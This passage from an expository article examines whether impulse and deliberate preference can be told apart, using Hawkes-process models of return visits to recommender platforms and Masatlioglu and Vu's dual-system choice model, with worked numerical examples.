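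Bonnet, Dion-Blanc and Sadeler Perrin (2024), in *Testing procedures based on maximum likelihood estimation for Marked Hawkes processes*, need a similar condition in a simpler setting. In a marked process, each event has a measured property, its mark, such as the magnitude of an earthquake. In their model, a single number scales the event's effect. They prove that the parameters are identifiable if each type of event occurs with at least two different marks. If the mark took only one value, its influence could not be separated from the general strength of the effect.

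Another assumption is that the session on offer stays the same throughout at least one interval of time, as when a person logs in twice before the feed has refreshed. The printed proof uses this interval to find the decay rates. It has a single symbol for both times, so without the interval the content would change as the effect decayed. The derivation above does not need the interval for that purpose. However, a visit has zero probability of falling at any given instant, so content available only for an instant would never appear in the data. The printed spanning assumption requires only that suitable content exist at some time, but each of the kinds of content that together span the features must be available for a stretch of time or have a positive chance of appearing.

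Finally, Agarwal and colleagues assume that the content of a session, which may be random, is independent of when the person visited in the past. If a platform instead showed gossip mainly to people in the middle of a burst of visits, quick returns would follow gossip partly because those people were already visiting often. The intensity formula can account for the burst if it describes earlier visits correctly, but any error in that description would distort the estimated effect of gossip.

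### Whether a longer record leads to the right answer

Identifiability does not by itself make maximum likelihood consistent. For consistency, Agarwal and colleagues cite a theorem from Guo, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Consistency and Computation of Regularized MLEs for Multivariate Hawkes Processes*. That theorem covers processes with several types of event, each of which can trigger the others. It establishes consistency under four conditions:

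- the parameters lie in a compact set, which is bounded and includes its own edges, the baseline rates stay above some positive minimum, and the triggering effects are well behaved;
- the process is stationary, so that its statistical behaviour does not change over calendar time;
- different parameter values imply different triggering effects;
- the triggering effects fade quickly enough.

Exponential effects satisfy the last condition, as long as the decay rate cannot fall below some positive minimum. But the theorem, as Guo and colleagues state it, does not cover Agarwal and colleagues' recommender model. In the theorem, a triggering effect depends only on the types of event, the parameters and the elapsed time, whereas in the recommender model it also depends on what the person saw, so two visits by the same person can have different effects. Agarwal and colleagues remark that the known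 identifiability results are mainly for effects whose sizes do not vary.

The difference matters because a longer record does not always help, even when all the identifiability conditions are met. Suppose a platform shows a person both gossip and tutorials for the first two weeks, and only gossip after that. The content spans both features, so the vectors are identifiable. But after the second week no visit follows a tutorial, so the estimate of how tutorials affect this person will be about as rough after ten years as it was after two weeks.

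Agarwal and colleagues define consistency for a growing number of samples from the same distribution. The example doesn't threaten consistency in this sense, because every new sample would include another two weeks of varied content. Data from many users with the same preferences might approximate such samples, and the paper suggests pooling users who seem very similar. For one person with one history, though, more data means a longer record, so consistency requires the variation in content to keep recurring.

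The theorem can be applied to the model if content comes in a limited number of kinds and the platform draws each session's kind at random, with fixed probabilities and regardless of past visits. Visits to each kind of content, such as gossip or tutorials, are then treated as a separate type of event. If half of all sessions are gossip and half are tutorials, each type of visit occurs at a rate of λ(t)/2. Each type raises both rates by its own fixed curves, so the effects depend only on type and elapsed time, as the theorem requires. The likelihood still has its maximum at the same parameter values. For stationarity, the average number of visits that one visit triggers, weighted by how often each kind of content appears, must be below 1.

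The consistency argument still needs one repair. Requiring the vectors to have norms below 1 does not define a compact set, because it leaves out the edge, where the norm equals 1. Requiring only that the decay rates be unequal does not define one either. An analyst would have to set limits in advance, for example that the norms are at most 0.99, that r₁ exceeds r₂ by at least 0.01, and that both rates lie within a chosen range. If the true values fall within those limits, consistency follows.

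Davis, Kresin and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Representations of Univariate Marked Hawkes Processes*, develop the general conversion from marks to types. They divide the possible marks into K groups, treat each group as a type, and show that the resulting parameters are identifiable. Their version gives each type's effect on every other its own size and decay rate, so it needs 2K² + K parameters, or 210 for ten types. Because its link is linear, the recommender model needs far fewer. With ten features, it has 23 parameters: two vectors of ten numbers, two decay rates and a baseline.

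For content that varies continuously, the nearest result is in Clinet (2020), *Quasi-likelihood analysis for marked point processes and application to marked Hawkes processes*. It covers maximum likelihood for marked Hawkes processes and, under stricter stability conditions, allows marks to depend on earlier marks. But in the Hawkes model that Clinet analyses, a mark multiplies the whole triggering curve by a single number. This cannot produce the difference between gossip and tutorials, because the curve for session B starts at about half the height of the curve for A and ends up at four times its height. A more general theorem in the same paper does not have this restriction, but applying it here would require verifying that the relevant long-run averages converge fast enough in the recommender model.

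Davis and colleagues observe that researchers often conjecture, without proof, that the known properties of maximum likelihood extend to marked processes. In Agarwal and colleagues' case, the conjecture can be proved when a limited number of kinds of content rotate at random, but it fails for some fixed schedules.

### Why the slow component counts as utility

The argument so far recovers a fast component and a slow one, but it does not show that either is utility. Swapping a₁ with a₂, r₁ with r₂ and u₁ with u₂ leaves the intensity unchanged, because it only reorders the two terms of a sum. The theorem's only condition on the decay rates is that they differ. The components get their names from the model's definition, which requires r₂ to be smaller than r₁.

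This is the label swap of session lengths again, except that here an assumption resolves it. The sizes in sessions A and B show the effect of the choice:

| | Fast component | Slow component | If slow means utility | If fast means utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session A | 0.4 | 0.1 | utility triggers 0.1 visits | utility triggers 0.4 visits |
| Session B | 0.1 | 0.4 | utility triggers 0.4 visits | utility triggers 0.1 visits |

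Both readings have the same likelihood for every possible record of visits, so more data would not help to choose between them. The mathematics also gives the components no psychological meaning. *The statistical significance of multivariate Hawkes processes fitted to limit order book data* (2016) applies the same sum of exponentials to orders on a financial market, where each exponential represents a timescale and needs no name. The sizes of the components in that model add up to the expected number of triggered events, as a₁ and a₂ do here.

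Agarwal and colleagues justify their choice of names by arguing that high-utility sessions give people a lasting reason to return, whereas people who come back only for the pull of the content soon get bored. They cite evidence that utility correlates positively with long-term retention, and they expect the method to give better "directional" information than engagement does, at least in aggregate. That expectation is reasonable for averages, but the correlation gives less support to the ranking of particular items, because it could hold across a whole platform even if some content had a pull that was both unwanted and long-lasting.

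Suppose session B were a gambling game instead of a tutorial, and it left the person craving another round for days. If its returns followed the same curve, the estimates would again be 0.1 and 0.4, and the model would count the craving as utility. A platform that ranked items by u₂ would then promote the game over session A. In the example, u₁ and u₂ point in exactly opposite directions, so if they were mislabelled, the ranking would put the items with the least utility first.

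The paper sets aside one form of addiction, in which a person's presence on the platform may have little to do with their experience there. A habit of opening an app every morning, whatever the person saw the day before, would mainly raise the baseline μ and leave both sizes unchanged. The gambling game is different because particular content triggers the returns. Only the assumption about decay rates rules out the gambling game.

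The model can also make mistakes in the other direction. A cook who follows a recipe online may come back within the hour for the next step, and the model would attribute that return to impulse. Other useful sessions make a return less likely, such as watching a repair video that helps someone fix a tap. The effect sizes in the model are always positive, so it can at most assign such a session a small effect. Bonnet and colleagues also consider processes in which an event can lower the rate of later ones, but they report that nobody has yet proved those models identifiable when the effects depend on marks.

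Testing whether the components are named correctly would require evidence of what people want other than their return times. If people who had seen session B said days later that they were glad to be drawn back, their answers would support calling its slow component utility, but if they regretted it, the same curve would need the other name.

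## What logged data must contain for the estimate to work

A guarantee about unlimited data does not establish how much data is enough. Agarwal and colleagues examined this question using a simulated user whose true preferences they had set, so they could compare the estimates with those preferences.

### A simulated user with a very long record

The simulated platform offered 1,000 items with 10 features each. The baseline was 0.3 and the decay rates were 4 and 1, as in the example of sessions A and B. For each session, the program drew one to six items at random. It grouped the sessions into samples of 1,000 because the time to compute the likelihood grows with the square of the number of sessions.

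The error of an estimate was its distance from the true value, divided by the size of the true value. Errors were roughly 1% to 10%, and shrank as the number of samples rose towards 1,100. In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used 1,024 samples, kept the slow rate at 1 and varied the fast rate from 1 to 5. With both rates at 1, the estimates of the two user vectors were badly wrong, although those of the baseline and the decay rates were still reasonably accurate. The errors fell sharply as the rates moved apart, and levelled off at a fast rate of about 4.

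To test the estimates, they compared the ten best items by estimated u₂ with the ten best by the estimated sum u₁ + u₂, which stood in for a platform that ranks by engagement. Ranking by u₂ gave a utility of 0.5 per session, the highest possible in this set-up. Ranking by the sum did far worse when moreishness and utility conflicted, and even a slight conflict cut its utility almost in half.

The drop was so abrupt partly because of the catalogue. Every item lay close to one of ten directions at right angles to each other, so the top of the ranking held either useful items or moreish ones. If the catalogue had also contained items that combined the two, those would have ranked higher on the sum. When u₁ and u₂ are at right angles, such an item has a utility of about 0.43, a loss of only 15%. In a further simulation with two kinds of item, useful and moreish, the utility of the engagement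 ranking rose steadily with the share of useful items in the catalogue.

The experiment on decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions, or just over a million visits by one user. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to reach that total. Even that estimate is generous, because the simulated user makes only about 0.7 visits per unit of time. At ten visits a day, one unit would be about 100 minutes, and the utility effect, which is supposed to last, would halve in little over an hour. If the unit is a day, as it was for sessions A and B, the record covers about 4,000 years.

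Sampling errors typically shrink with the square root of the amount of data. An estimate that is 2% off after 280 years would therefore be about 33% off after one year.

Pooling data from very similar users would shorten the wait, and the platform could then refine the estimate for each person. In principle, 280 such people could supply as much data in one year as one person supplies in 280 years. But the platform must first know that the users are similar, and if it judges this by engagement, it may group people who watch the same videos for different reasons.

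Pooling data across users can produce an apparent conflict between impulse and utility that no individual has. Suppose each session triggers 0.5 further visits for everyone, but half the group respond only at rate 4 and the other half only at rate 1. The group's average curve is then exactly that of one person with a₁ = a₂ = 0.25. An analyst who treated the group as a single user would find both impulse and utility, although each member has only one of them.

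A more cautious approach is to share only the decay rates. *The Multivariate Community Hawkes Model for Dependent Relational Events in Continuous-time Networks* (2022) uses one fixed set of decay rates for the whole network and estimates the weight of each rate for each pair of groups. Fixing the rates makes estimation much easier, but poorly chosen rates can make the fit much worse.

The simulations tested the estimation procedure on data generated by the model it assumes, so they could not test whether people behave like that model. Agarwal and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet tried the procedure in a real-world setting, and no test on real logs appears to have followed. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) also models users with a habitual and a goal-directed system, but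 those users are simulated too. Anwar and colleagues came closer with a two-component recommender that outperformed its rivals on real data from the film site MovieLens, but it learns from ratings and choices, not return times.

### When similar decay rates leave the likelihood nearly flat

If the two decay rates are equal, even perfectly varied content reveals only the sum of the two sizes, u₁ + u₂. The comparison of rankings used this sum to represent engagement, so a platform that studies return times would learn no more about utility than the engagement ranking already contains.

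Rates that are close but not equal also cause trouble. The model is identifiable, but quite different parameter values fit almost equally well, which statisticians call weak identification. With rates of 4 and 1, 77% of the visits that session A directly triggers come within half a day, compared with 49% for session B. With rates of 1.2 and 1, the shares are 44% and 41%. Even an observer who knew the rates and which visits each session had triggered would need about 75 times as many triggered visits to detect this smaller difference.

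An observer who must also estimate the rates is in a worse position. Consider two people with a slow rate of 1. The first has a fast rate of 1.2, and each session triggers 0.25 visits through impulse and 0.25 through utility. The second has a fast rate of 1.4, and the sizes are 0.125 and 0.375. This is how much a session adds to the rate of visits for each of them:

| Days since the session | First person (impulse triggers half) | Second person (impulse triggers a quarter) |
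|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.314 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Both curves have an area of 0.5, and both start at the same height, which is

a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ = (a₁ + a₂)r₂ + a₁(r₁ − r₂)

When the rates are close, the area and the starting height almost completely determine the curve. The impulse effect affects the height only through its product with the gap between the rates, so doubling the gap and halving the impulse effect leaves the height unchanged. The likelihood is almost the same for all combinations with the same product, so small random variations in the data determine where it peaks.

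Suppose an observer could record the delays of triggered visits without any spontaneous visits mixed in. With known rates of 4 and 1, about 14 visits triggered by session A would typically bring the odds in favour of A over B to 20 to 1. Distinguishing between the two people in the table at the same odds would take about 24,000 visits.

When the decay rates are close, the labels also become unreliable, because they depend on which rate is larger. *LOB modeling using Hawkes processes with a state-dependent factor* (2021) uses the same rule for trading on financial markets. If the true rates are 1.2 and 1, sampling error can easily reverse the order of the estimates. The platform would then rank by moreishness when it was meant to rank by utility.

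Even a single decay rate is hard to estimate. Santos, Lemmerich and Helic (2021), in *Surfacing Estimation Uncertainty in the Decay Parameters of Hawkes Processes*, simulated 100 records at a time from a process with a decay rate of 1.2. A wide range of rates around the true one fitted about equally well, and the best fit was not always at the true rate. *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026), a study of pain events in sickle cell disease, describes a ridge in the likelihood, where different parameter values fit almost equally well as long as they imply the same average number of triggered events. Data provide little evidence about decay when each event triggers few others, or when its effect usually dies out before the next event. For example, a log of someone who opens an app once a week contains very little information about an effect that lasts for hours.

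### Content that depends on the person's past

Agarwal and colleagues drew their simulated content at random, but real recommenders choose content based on past behaviour. The log therefore reflects the system's predictions about a person as well as the person's response to what they were shown. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing hours at Netflix.

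Suppose someone visits 1.2 times a day in free weeks and 0.3 times a day in busy weeks, with equally many of each, and that no session affects later visits. The recommender responds to frequent visits with more gossip, showing it in 80% of sessions in free weeks and 20% in busy weeks, and shows tutorials in the rest. So 94% of gossip sessions fall in free weeks, compared with half of tutorial sessions, and visits average 1.15 a day after gossip and 0.75 a day after a tutorial. A model with a constant baseline would attribute this difference to the content.

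It would also tend to count the extra visits as utility, because a free week lasts long enough for them to tail off slowly. If the free spells were half-hour train journeys, the same error would show up as impulse. The component that a hidden cause distorts depends on how long the cause lasts.

The estimate requires logs of varied content, but a platform that acts on the estimate has a reason to remove that variation. If it underestimates how much someone values tutorials, it stops showing them, so the error can persist. An overestimate leads it to show more tutorials, which produces data that can correct the error.

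### Moving baselines, learned features and strategic users

Agarwal and colleagues propose handling habits and seasons with a baseline that changes over time, μ(t). This works best for regular rhythms, such as more visits in the evening, which an analyst can estimate from many repetitions. Free and busy weeks come at irregular times, and a baseline flexible enough to follow them could also absorb the slow component, since a run of visits after a valuable session can look just like a period of free time.

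Preferences also change over time. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adjusting how often the platform collects data, so that preferences are roughly constant within each period. But shorter periods contain fewer sessions, which makes sampling errors larger. Pooling old and new records is also risky. When Santos and colleagues combined records from two processes with different decay rates, the distribution of the estimates became distorted in a new way.

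Another difficulty is that the model treats the item features as known. Agarwal and colleagues allow the platform to learn them partly from engagement, and use return times only to estimate the user vectors. But engagement mixes impulse and utility, so the features may not distinguish items that differ in their balance of the two. If the same people watch a gossip video and a tutorial for equally long, the two may get almost the same feature vector. The model must then give them almost the same a₁ and a₂, even if people return at quite different times after each. Features taken from the content itself, such as its subject, would avoid this problem. One could conceivably also learn the features from return times together with the user vectors, but Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this makes identification harder.

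Strategic refusals, which pay only for users who look far enough ahead, also distort the log. Shirali gives a formula for how far that is. Let R_t be the reward from the tempting item and R_p the reward from the preferred one. If other users' behaviour pushes the algorithm strongly towards the tempting item, refusing is worthwhile only for someone whose planning horizon, in interactions, is longer than

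R_p / (R_p − R_t)

If the preferred item has a reward of 5, the threshold is 5 interactions when the tempting item's reward is 4, and 2 when it is 2.5. A person who plans eight interactions ahead refuses the tempting item in both cases, so we can't tell from the refusals whether it is nearly as good as the preferred item or only half as good. A person who plans four ahead always accepts it in the first case and never in the second. The logged choices therefore depend on patience as well as preference. If users can click to express disinterest, with a penalty of 0.1, and they spend three times as long on the tempting item as on the preferred one, the threshold in the first case falls from 5 to about 3.8.

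*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates users who adapt how readily they click. These users generally end up better off than those with a fixed clicking habit, while the platform does worse. Strategic behaviour could also affect return times, because users who knew that a platform ranked by them would have a reason to plan their returns.

One person can also want different things in different sessions. Shirali describes a listener who wants calm music while working but a favourite, more distracting singer while relaxing. A model with one fixed pair of user vectors would average the two intentions, and its recommendations might suit neither.

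### Random variation in what people see

A platform can break the link between content and a person's circumstances by choosing some of the content at random. Suppose that in the example of free and busy weeks, it randomly chooses the content of every tenth session. Of these sessions, 80% still fall in free weeks, but that share is now the same for gossip and tutorials. The average rate of visits afterwards is 1.02 a day for both, so the false effect disappears.

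Netflix's recommender already includes some random exploration, which helps it learn. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used this to separate the effect of a recommendation from the tastes of the person who receives it. They modelled the daily choices of about 2 million users in the United States, over 35 days, among roughly 7,000 titles and the option of watching nothing. In their model, the appeal of title j to person i on day t is

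A_it · B_j + (a bonus if the title is recommended) + noise

A_it summarises the person's current tastes, inferred from what they have watched, and B_j describes the title. The bonus depends on the title and on how prominently it appears on the homepage.

Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, so Zielnicki and colleagues compare people who have the same values for the features the recommender uses but who see different titles because of exploration. If those who see a title watch it more often, the recommendation must be the cause, provided the analyst accounts for everything that influenced both what was recommended and what the viewer chose.

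Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as scripted shows, and fewer from outside it. When the less visible titles lost viewers, they measured what share of the loss went to each of the other titles, or to watching nothing. They also predicted these shares with the model, which they had fitted to users outside the eight groups. The predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.86.

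People who receive a recommendation for a title are much more likely to watch it than an average person who does not. In the model, 51.3% of that difference arises because the recommender picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8% is the effect the recommendation would have on anyone, and the remaining 41.9% is its additional effect on the people picked. An analyst working from the raw log who credited the whole difference to the recommendation would overstate its effect about twofold.

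Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that entirely random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%. If the loss is proportional to the share of sessions randomised, randomising a tenth of them would reduce engagement by about 1.6%. It would also yield little data per person, since someone with ten visits a day would have one randomised session a day. If the analyst relied on those sessions alone, the 280 years would become 2,800, so the analyst would have to pool data across people.

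Platforms also randomise whole versions of a recommender. Aridor and colleagues report an experiment with 8.5 million users in which Netflix kept a control group on a frozen version for 60 days while the other group received every update. Group assignment changes what people see and does not depend on their free time or mood. But the updates change many recommendations at once, so a difference in return visits between the groups would not show which content caused it.

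Random variation at Netflix separates the effect of showing a title from the person's taste for it, but that taste may combine impulse and deliberate preference. The term A_it · B_j covers whatever attracts a person to a title apart from the recommendation, whether they value the title on reflection or find it hard to resist. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore make no precise claims about how much the recommendations benefit users.

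## Recovering both components from choices across different menus

The dessert record came from one menu, cake or fruit, and it fitted infinitely many combinations of impulse and preference. If a canteen adds pie on some days and drops cake on others, the record shows how the same person chooses from many different menus. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that, under certain assumptions, such a record is enough to determine the person's deliberate ranking of the options, how often that ranking governs the choice, and how strongly each option appeals on impulse.

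### Why pairs are not enough

Their Dual-System Thinking model gives the person a fixed ranking, which orders all the options by deliberate preference without ties. Each option x also has a weight w(x), a positive number that measures its appeal on impulse. With probability α, the person takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. Otherwise they pick at random, with chances proportional to the weights, as in a rule that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. For a menu S,

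chance of x = α × (1 if x ranks highest in S, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × w(x) / (total weight of the options in S)

Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can scale the weights to add up to 1. The weights can order the options differently from the preference ranking, and when they do, impulse conflicts with preference.

Suppose the canteen serves fruit, cake, pie and ice cream, but only two at a time. Fruit gets 40% of the choices against each of the others, cake gets 60% against each of the others, and pie gets 60% against ice cream. These numbers come from an example of Masatlioglu and Vu's, which uses letters instead of desserts. The person they have in mind is the first one in this table, but the second would produce the same choices in all six pairs:

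| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate ranking | fruit, cake, pie, ice cream | cake, pie, ice cream, fruit |
| Deliberate share α | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weight of fruit | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Weight of each other dessert | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Fruit against cake | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.40 |
| Cake against pie | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.60 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.60 |

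Fruit is the first person's favourite and the second person's least favourite. It has weak appeal for the first person, but their deliberate choices partly make up for this. It has average appeal for the second person, who never chooses it deliberately.

Pairs would be enough if people never acted on impulse. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, studies people who always pick their true favourite. Their choice from each pair shows which option they rank higher, and larger menus add nothing to a complete set of pairs. Pairs would also reveal the ranking if the observer knew that α was above 0.5, because people would then choose the preferred option most of the time, whatever impulse favoured. In the dessert example α is 0.2, and most choices go against fruit in every pair that includes it.

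### What a third option does to the odds

Under Luce's rule alone, adding pie to the menu would not affect the odds of fruit against cake, meaning the chance of fruit divided by the chance of cake. Pie would take the same proportion of choices from each. Deliberate choices upset this balance. If fruit ranks highest, pie takes some of the impulsive choices of fruit and cake but none of the deliberate choices of fruit, so the odds move in fruit's favour. The formula for the model gives

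odds of fruit against cake = w(fruit)/w(cake) + α/(1 − α) × (total weight on the menu)/w(cake)

For the first person, the odds are 0.67 when the menu has only fruit and cake. Adding pie raises the total weight from 0.4 to 0.7 and the odds to 0.92.

When the menu has only cake and pie, cake gets all the deliberate choices, and the odds of cake against pie are 1.5. Once fruit is added, it gets those choices instead, and the odds fall to 1, the ratio of cake's weight to pie's.

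So when a pair grows into a menu of three, the highest-ranked option gains on both of the others, and the middle one loses ground to the lowest. The directions of these shifts reveal the ranking. In this table, a plus means that the odds of the dessert named first go up:

| Fruit against cake, when pie is added | Cake against pie, when fruit is added | Pie against fruit, when cake is added | Deliberate ranking |
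|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | − | fruit, cake, pie |
| − | + | − | cake, pie, fruit |
| − | − | + | pie, fruit, cake |
| + | + | − | fruit, pie, cake |
| − | + | + | cake, fruit, pie |
| + | − | + | pie, cake, fruit |

The table leaves out three pluses and three minuses because the model rules them out. One dessert must rank highest, and that dessert gains on both of the others. With three pluses, fruit would gain on cake, cake on pie, and pie on fruit, so no dessert would gain on both. The same argument rules out three minuses. If a person's record showed either pattern too clearly for chance to explain, the model would be wrong for that person.

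### The example worked through

Suppose the canteen now offers fruit, cake and pie together. The first person takes fruit in 11 of 35 cases (31%), and cake and pie in 12 of 35 each (34%). The three shifts are

- fruit against cake: 11/12 − 2/3 = +0.25
- cake against pie: 1 − 3/2 = −0.50
- pie against fruit: 12/11 − 3/2 = −0.41

This is the first row of the table, so the ranking is fruit, cake, pie. The menu of fruit, pie and ice cream produces the same three numbers, which puts ice cream below pie.

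With the ranking known, α follows from the choices that cannot be deliberate. When fruit is on the menu, all choices of cake or pie are impulsive, and they are equally common, so cake and pie have equal weights. Impulse therefore leads to pie half the time when only cake and pie are available. The person takes pie from that pair 40% of the time, always on impulse, so impulsive choices must make up 80% of the total:

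α = 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.2

The weights come from similar reasoning. Against fruit, ice cream gets 60% of all choices, which is three-quarters of the impulsive 80%, so its weight must be three times that of fruit. Against either cake or pie, it gets 40%, which is half of the impulsive choices, so ice cream, cake and pie have equal weights. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives 0.1 for fruit and 0.3 for each of the others.

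When α lies strictly between 0 and 1, no two combinations of α, ranking and weights produce the same choices. Choices from all the pairs and all the menus of three are enough to find the combination. If α were 0, the odds would never shift and there would be no ranking to find, and if it were 1, some options would never be chosen.

The person in the example chooses fruit least often from every menu of two or three desserts that includes it. An analyst who ranked the desserts by popularity on these menus would put fruit last, although the person ranks it first. The model also predicts that the person will choose fruit most often when all four desserts are available, 28% of the time against 24% for each of the others. Luce's rule on its own cannot produce such a reversal. The second person would choose cake 40% of the time from the full menu and each of the others 20%.

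The two people also differ on the menu of fruit, cake and pie, where the first would take cake 34% of the time and the second 47%. If these were the only two candidates, about 90 choices from that menu would typically be enough to favour the right one by 20 to 1. That is far fewer than the million visits in Agarwal and colleagues' simulation, although an observer who had to estimate every parameter would need more than 90.

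### What holds the result together

The argument assumes that α stays the same when the menu changes. Masatlioglu and Vu acknowledge that it may not, because comparing many options carefully takes more effort than comparing two. The method works by adding an option, so using it may itself change α.

If α can differ from menu to menu, the model fits almost anything. With three options, it can reproduce any record in which every option is sometimes chosen, unless the odds never shift. For example, someone might choose fruit over cake, cake over pie, and pie over fruit, each 75% of the time, but choose each equally often when all three are available. All three shifts are negative, so the model with a constant α cannot fit this record. The flexible version fits it with at least three different rankings, and these rankings disagree about which dessert is better in every pair.

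Even the example in which fruit ranks first depends on a constant α. Someone who ranks cake first and fruit last would make exactly the same choices from menus containing only fruit, cake and pie if the weights of the three were in the ratio 11 : 11 : 12, and if they deliberated over 16% to 23% of choices between two desserts but only 3% of choices among three. An observer who wrongly assumed a constant α would conclude that this person likes fruit best.

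An observer who already knows which option the person ranks highest can infer the ranking of the others from the shifts caused by adding that option, even when α varies. The observer generally still cannot determine the weights or the values of α. Assuming that impulse and preference are consistent would also allow the observer to infer the ranking, but only by ruling out any conflict between them.

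The model also rules out mistakes in deliberate choices. Suppose instead that both components follow Luce's rule, each with its own weights. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (Tang, 2020) reports that if each component accounts for half the choices, choices from menus of two and three options determine both sets of weights, but again not which set belongs to which component. If the shares are unequal, three options are not always enough to determine the weights, even when the observer knows the shares.

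Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that, with at least five options, choices from pairs alone determine such a mixture up to a label swap, except for a negligible set of parameter values. The theorem assumes that both components are noisy, so it does not cover a component that never makes mistakes. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, uses a mixture of the same form to model choices that a person delegates to an AI agent, with one set of weights for the person and one for the agent.

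### A fit to choices between delayed payments

Masatlioglu and Vu tested their model on data from Roelofsma and Read (2000), in *Intransitive intertemporal choice*. The 88 subjects chose between payments of 7 Dutch guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks. They saw the options in pairs and made one choice from each of the six. The last column gives the model's fitted values:

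| Choice | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 guilders over 8 | 68% | 63% |
| 7 guilders over 9 | 59% | 63% |
| 7 guilders over 10 | 60% | 63% |
| 8 guilders over 9 | 83% | 79% |
| 8 guilders over 10 | 68% | 73% |
| 9 guilders over 10 | 80% | 75% |

Most subjects took 7 guilders over 8, and even more took 8 over 9, but the majority for 7 over 9 was smaller than either. A standard logit model, which gives each option a fixed value plus random noise, implies that this last majority should be the largest. The Dual-System Thinking model can produce the observed pattern if its two components favour different options.

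The maximum likelihood estimate of α was 0.625. Adjusted R², which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, was 0.95 for the new model with four free parameters, 0.89 for covariance probit with eight, and 0.45 for logit with three. Covariance probit allows the noise in different options' values to be correlated. On another measure, McFadden's pseudo R², the new model and covariance probit tied at 0.14.

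The fit is good for so few parameters, but the deliberate ranking was not estimated. Masatlioglu and Vu assumed that people prefer the earlier payment in every pair, partly because this was the most common pattern among the subjects. The majority choices imply the same ranking if α is above 0.5. But the estimate of 0.625 came from a fit that already assumed the ranking, so it cannot be used as evidence for that ranking.

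A rough check suggests that the data give the assumed ranking some support. If we move the 7-guilder payment from first place to last, set α to 0.39 and give that payment nearly all the impulse weight, the fitted values miss the observed ones by up to 9 percentage points, compared with 5 in the published fit. With 88 subjects, sampling error alone would often move a percentage by 5 points. The alternative looks worse, but six percentages from one small sample are weak evidence about which payment people want on reflection.

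The data also contain no menus of three, so they cannot show the shifts in odds that identify the ranking, or whether α stays constant when an option is added. Some of the other data sets that Masatlioglu and Vu used include larger menus. In one of these, where 145 people chose under risk, the model's adjusted R² was 0.75, against 0.73 for the best alternative. On another data set with only pairs, covariance probit fitted better than the model (0.98 against 0.95), but it used 43 parameters and the model used nine.

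### One divided person or many different people

Each percentage in the payments data combines the choices of 88 people, and people may simply disagree. To see how disagreement can look like inner conflict, imagine 35 customers who never act on impulse and always follow a fixed ranking:

| Ranking | Customers |
|---|---|
| fruit, cake, pie | 9 |
| fruit, pie, cake | 2 |
| cake, fruit, pie | 3 |
| cake, pie, fruit | 9 |
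| pie, fruit, cake | 3 |
| pie, cake, fruit | 9 |

If the canteen offers fruit and cake, 14 of the 35 customers (40%) take fruit. Fruit also gets 40% against pie, and cake gets 60% against pie. If it offers all three, 11 customers take fruit, 12 take cake and 12 take pie. These are exactly the frequencies of the first person in the example. None of the 35 is giving in to temptation, and 18 of them like fruit least, but an analyst who had only the totals would infer a customer who prefers fruit on reflection and gives in to temptation 80% of the time.

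A population like this could produce any record that the model can, because both of the model's components are equivalent to drawing a ranking at random and following it. Economists call such models random utility models. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) notes that the randomness could lie in one individual's judgement or in unobserved differences between people. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, add that in the second case questions about rationality become questions about society as a whole, which they consider of little interest. An α estimated from pooled choices is similarly weak as a measure of self-control, since it may not describe any individual.

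Allowing both kinds of variation at once does not solve the problem. Masatlioglu and Vu show that a population of people who each follow their model, but with different parameters, can approximate any random utility model arbitrarily closely. The population's choice frequencies also do not generally reveal which rankings people hold. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) calls this a well-known difficulty, since different distributions of preferences can produce the same frequencies.

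Identification is easier when we know which choices came from the same person. If the canteen offered fruit, cake and pie twice, all 35 customers would repeat their first choice, while the divided person, drawing afresh each time, would do so only a third of the time. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that observing how choices from different menus are related also improves identification for choices between gambles. However, someone who remembers their first answer to a repeated question may give it again just to be consistent.

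The payments data provide some evidence of this kind, since each subject answered all six questions. About 18% of the subjects, or roughly 16 people, took the earlier payment every time. If all 88 had followed the fitted model, with a fresh draw for each question, we would expect about 11%, or 10 people, to do so. If the α of 0.625 instead meant that 62.5% of the subjects always deliberated and the rest never did, we would expect at least 55. The observed 16 is much closer to 10 but somewhat above it, which would happen if people differed in their preferences or if a person's state of mind lasted for several questions.

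Later evidence also points to differences between people. Scholten (2017), in *Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference*, notes that in earlier applications of one model of intransitive choice, each person made every choice only once, and researchers often combined the results. A later analysis of individuals' repeated choices rarely found patterns like the one in the payments data. A person could still be divided between impulse and deliberate preference without showing the pattern, but the two-component model's large advantage over logit came from that pattern.

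Intransitive choices can also be explained by a single way of valuing payments, without two components or two kinds of people. Scholten and Read's *Discounting by Intervals* proposes a model that can produce such choices, in which the discount people apply to a later payment depends on the interval between the two options as well as on how far away they are.

### Recovering the mix of types

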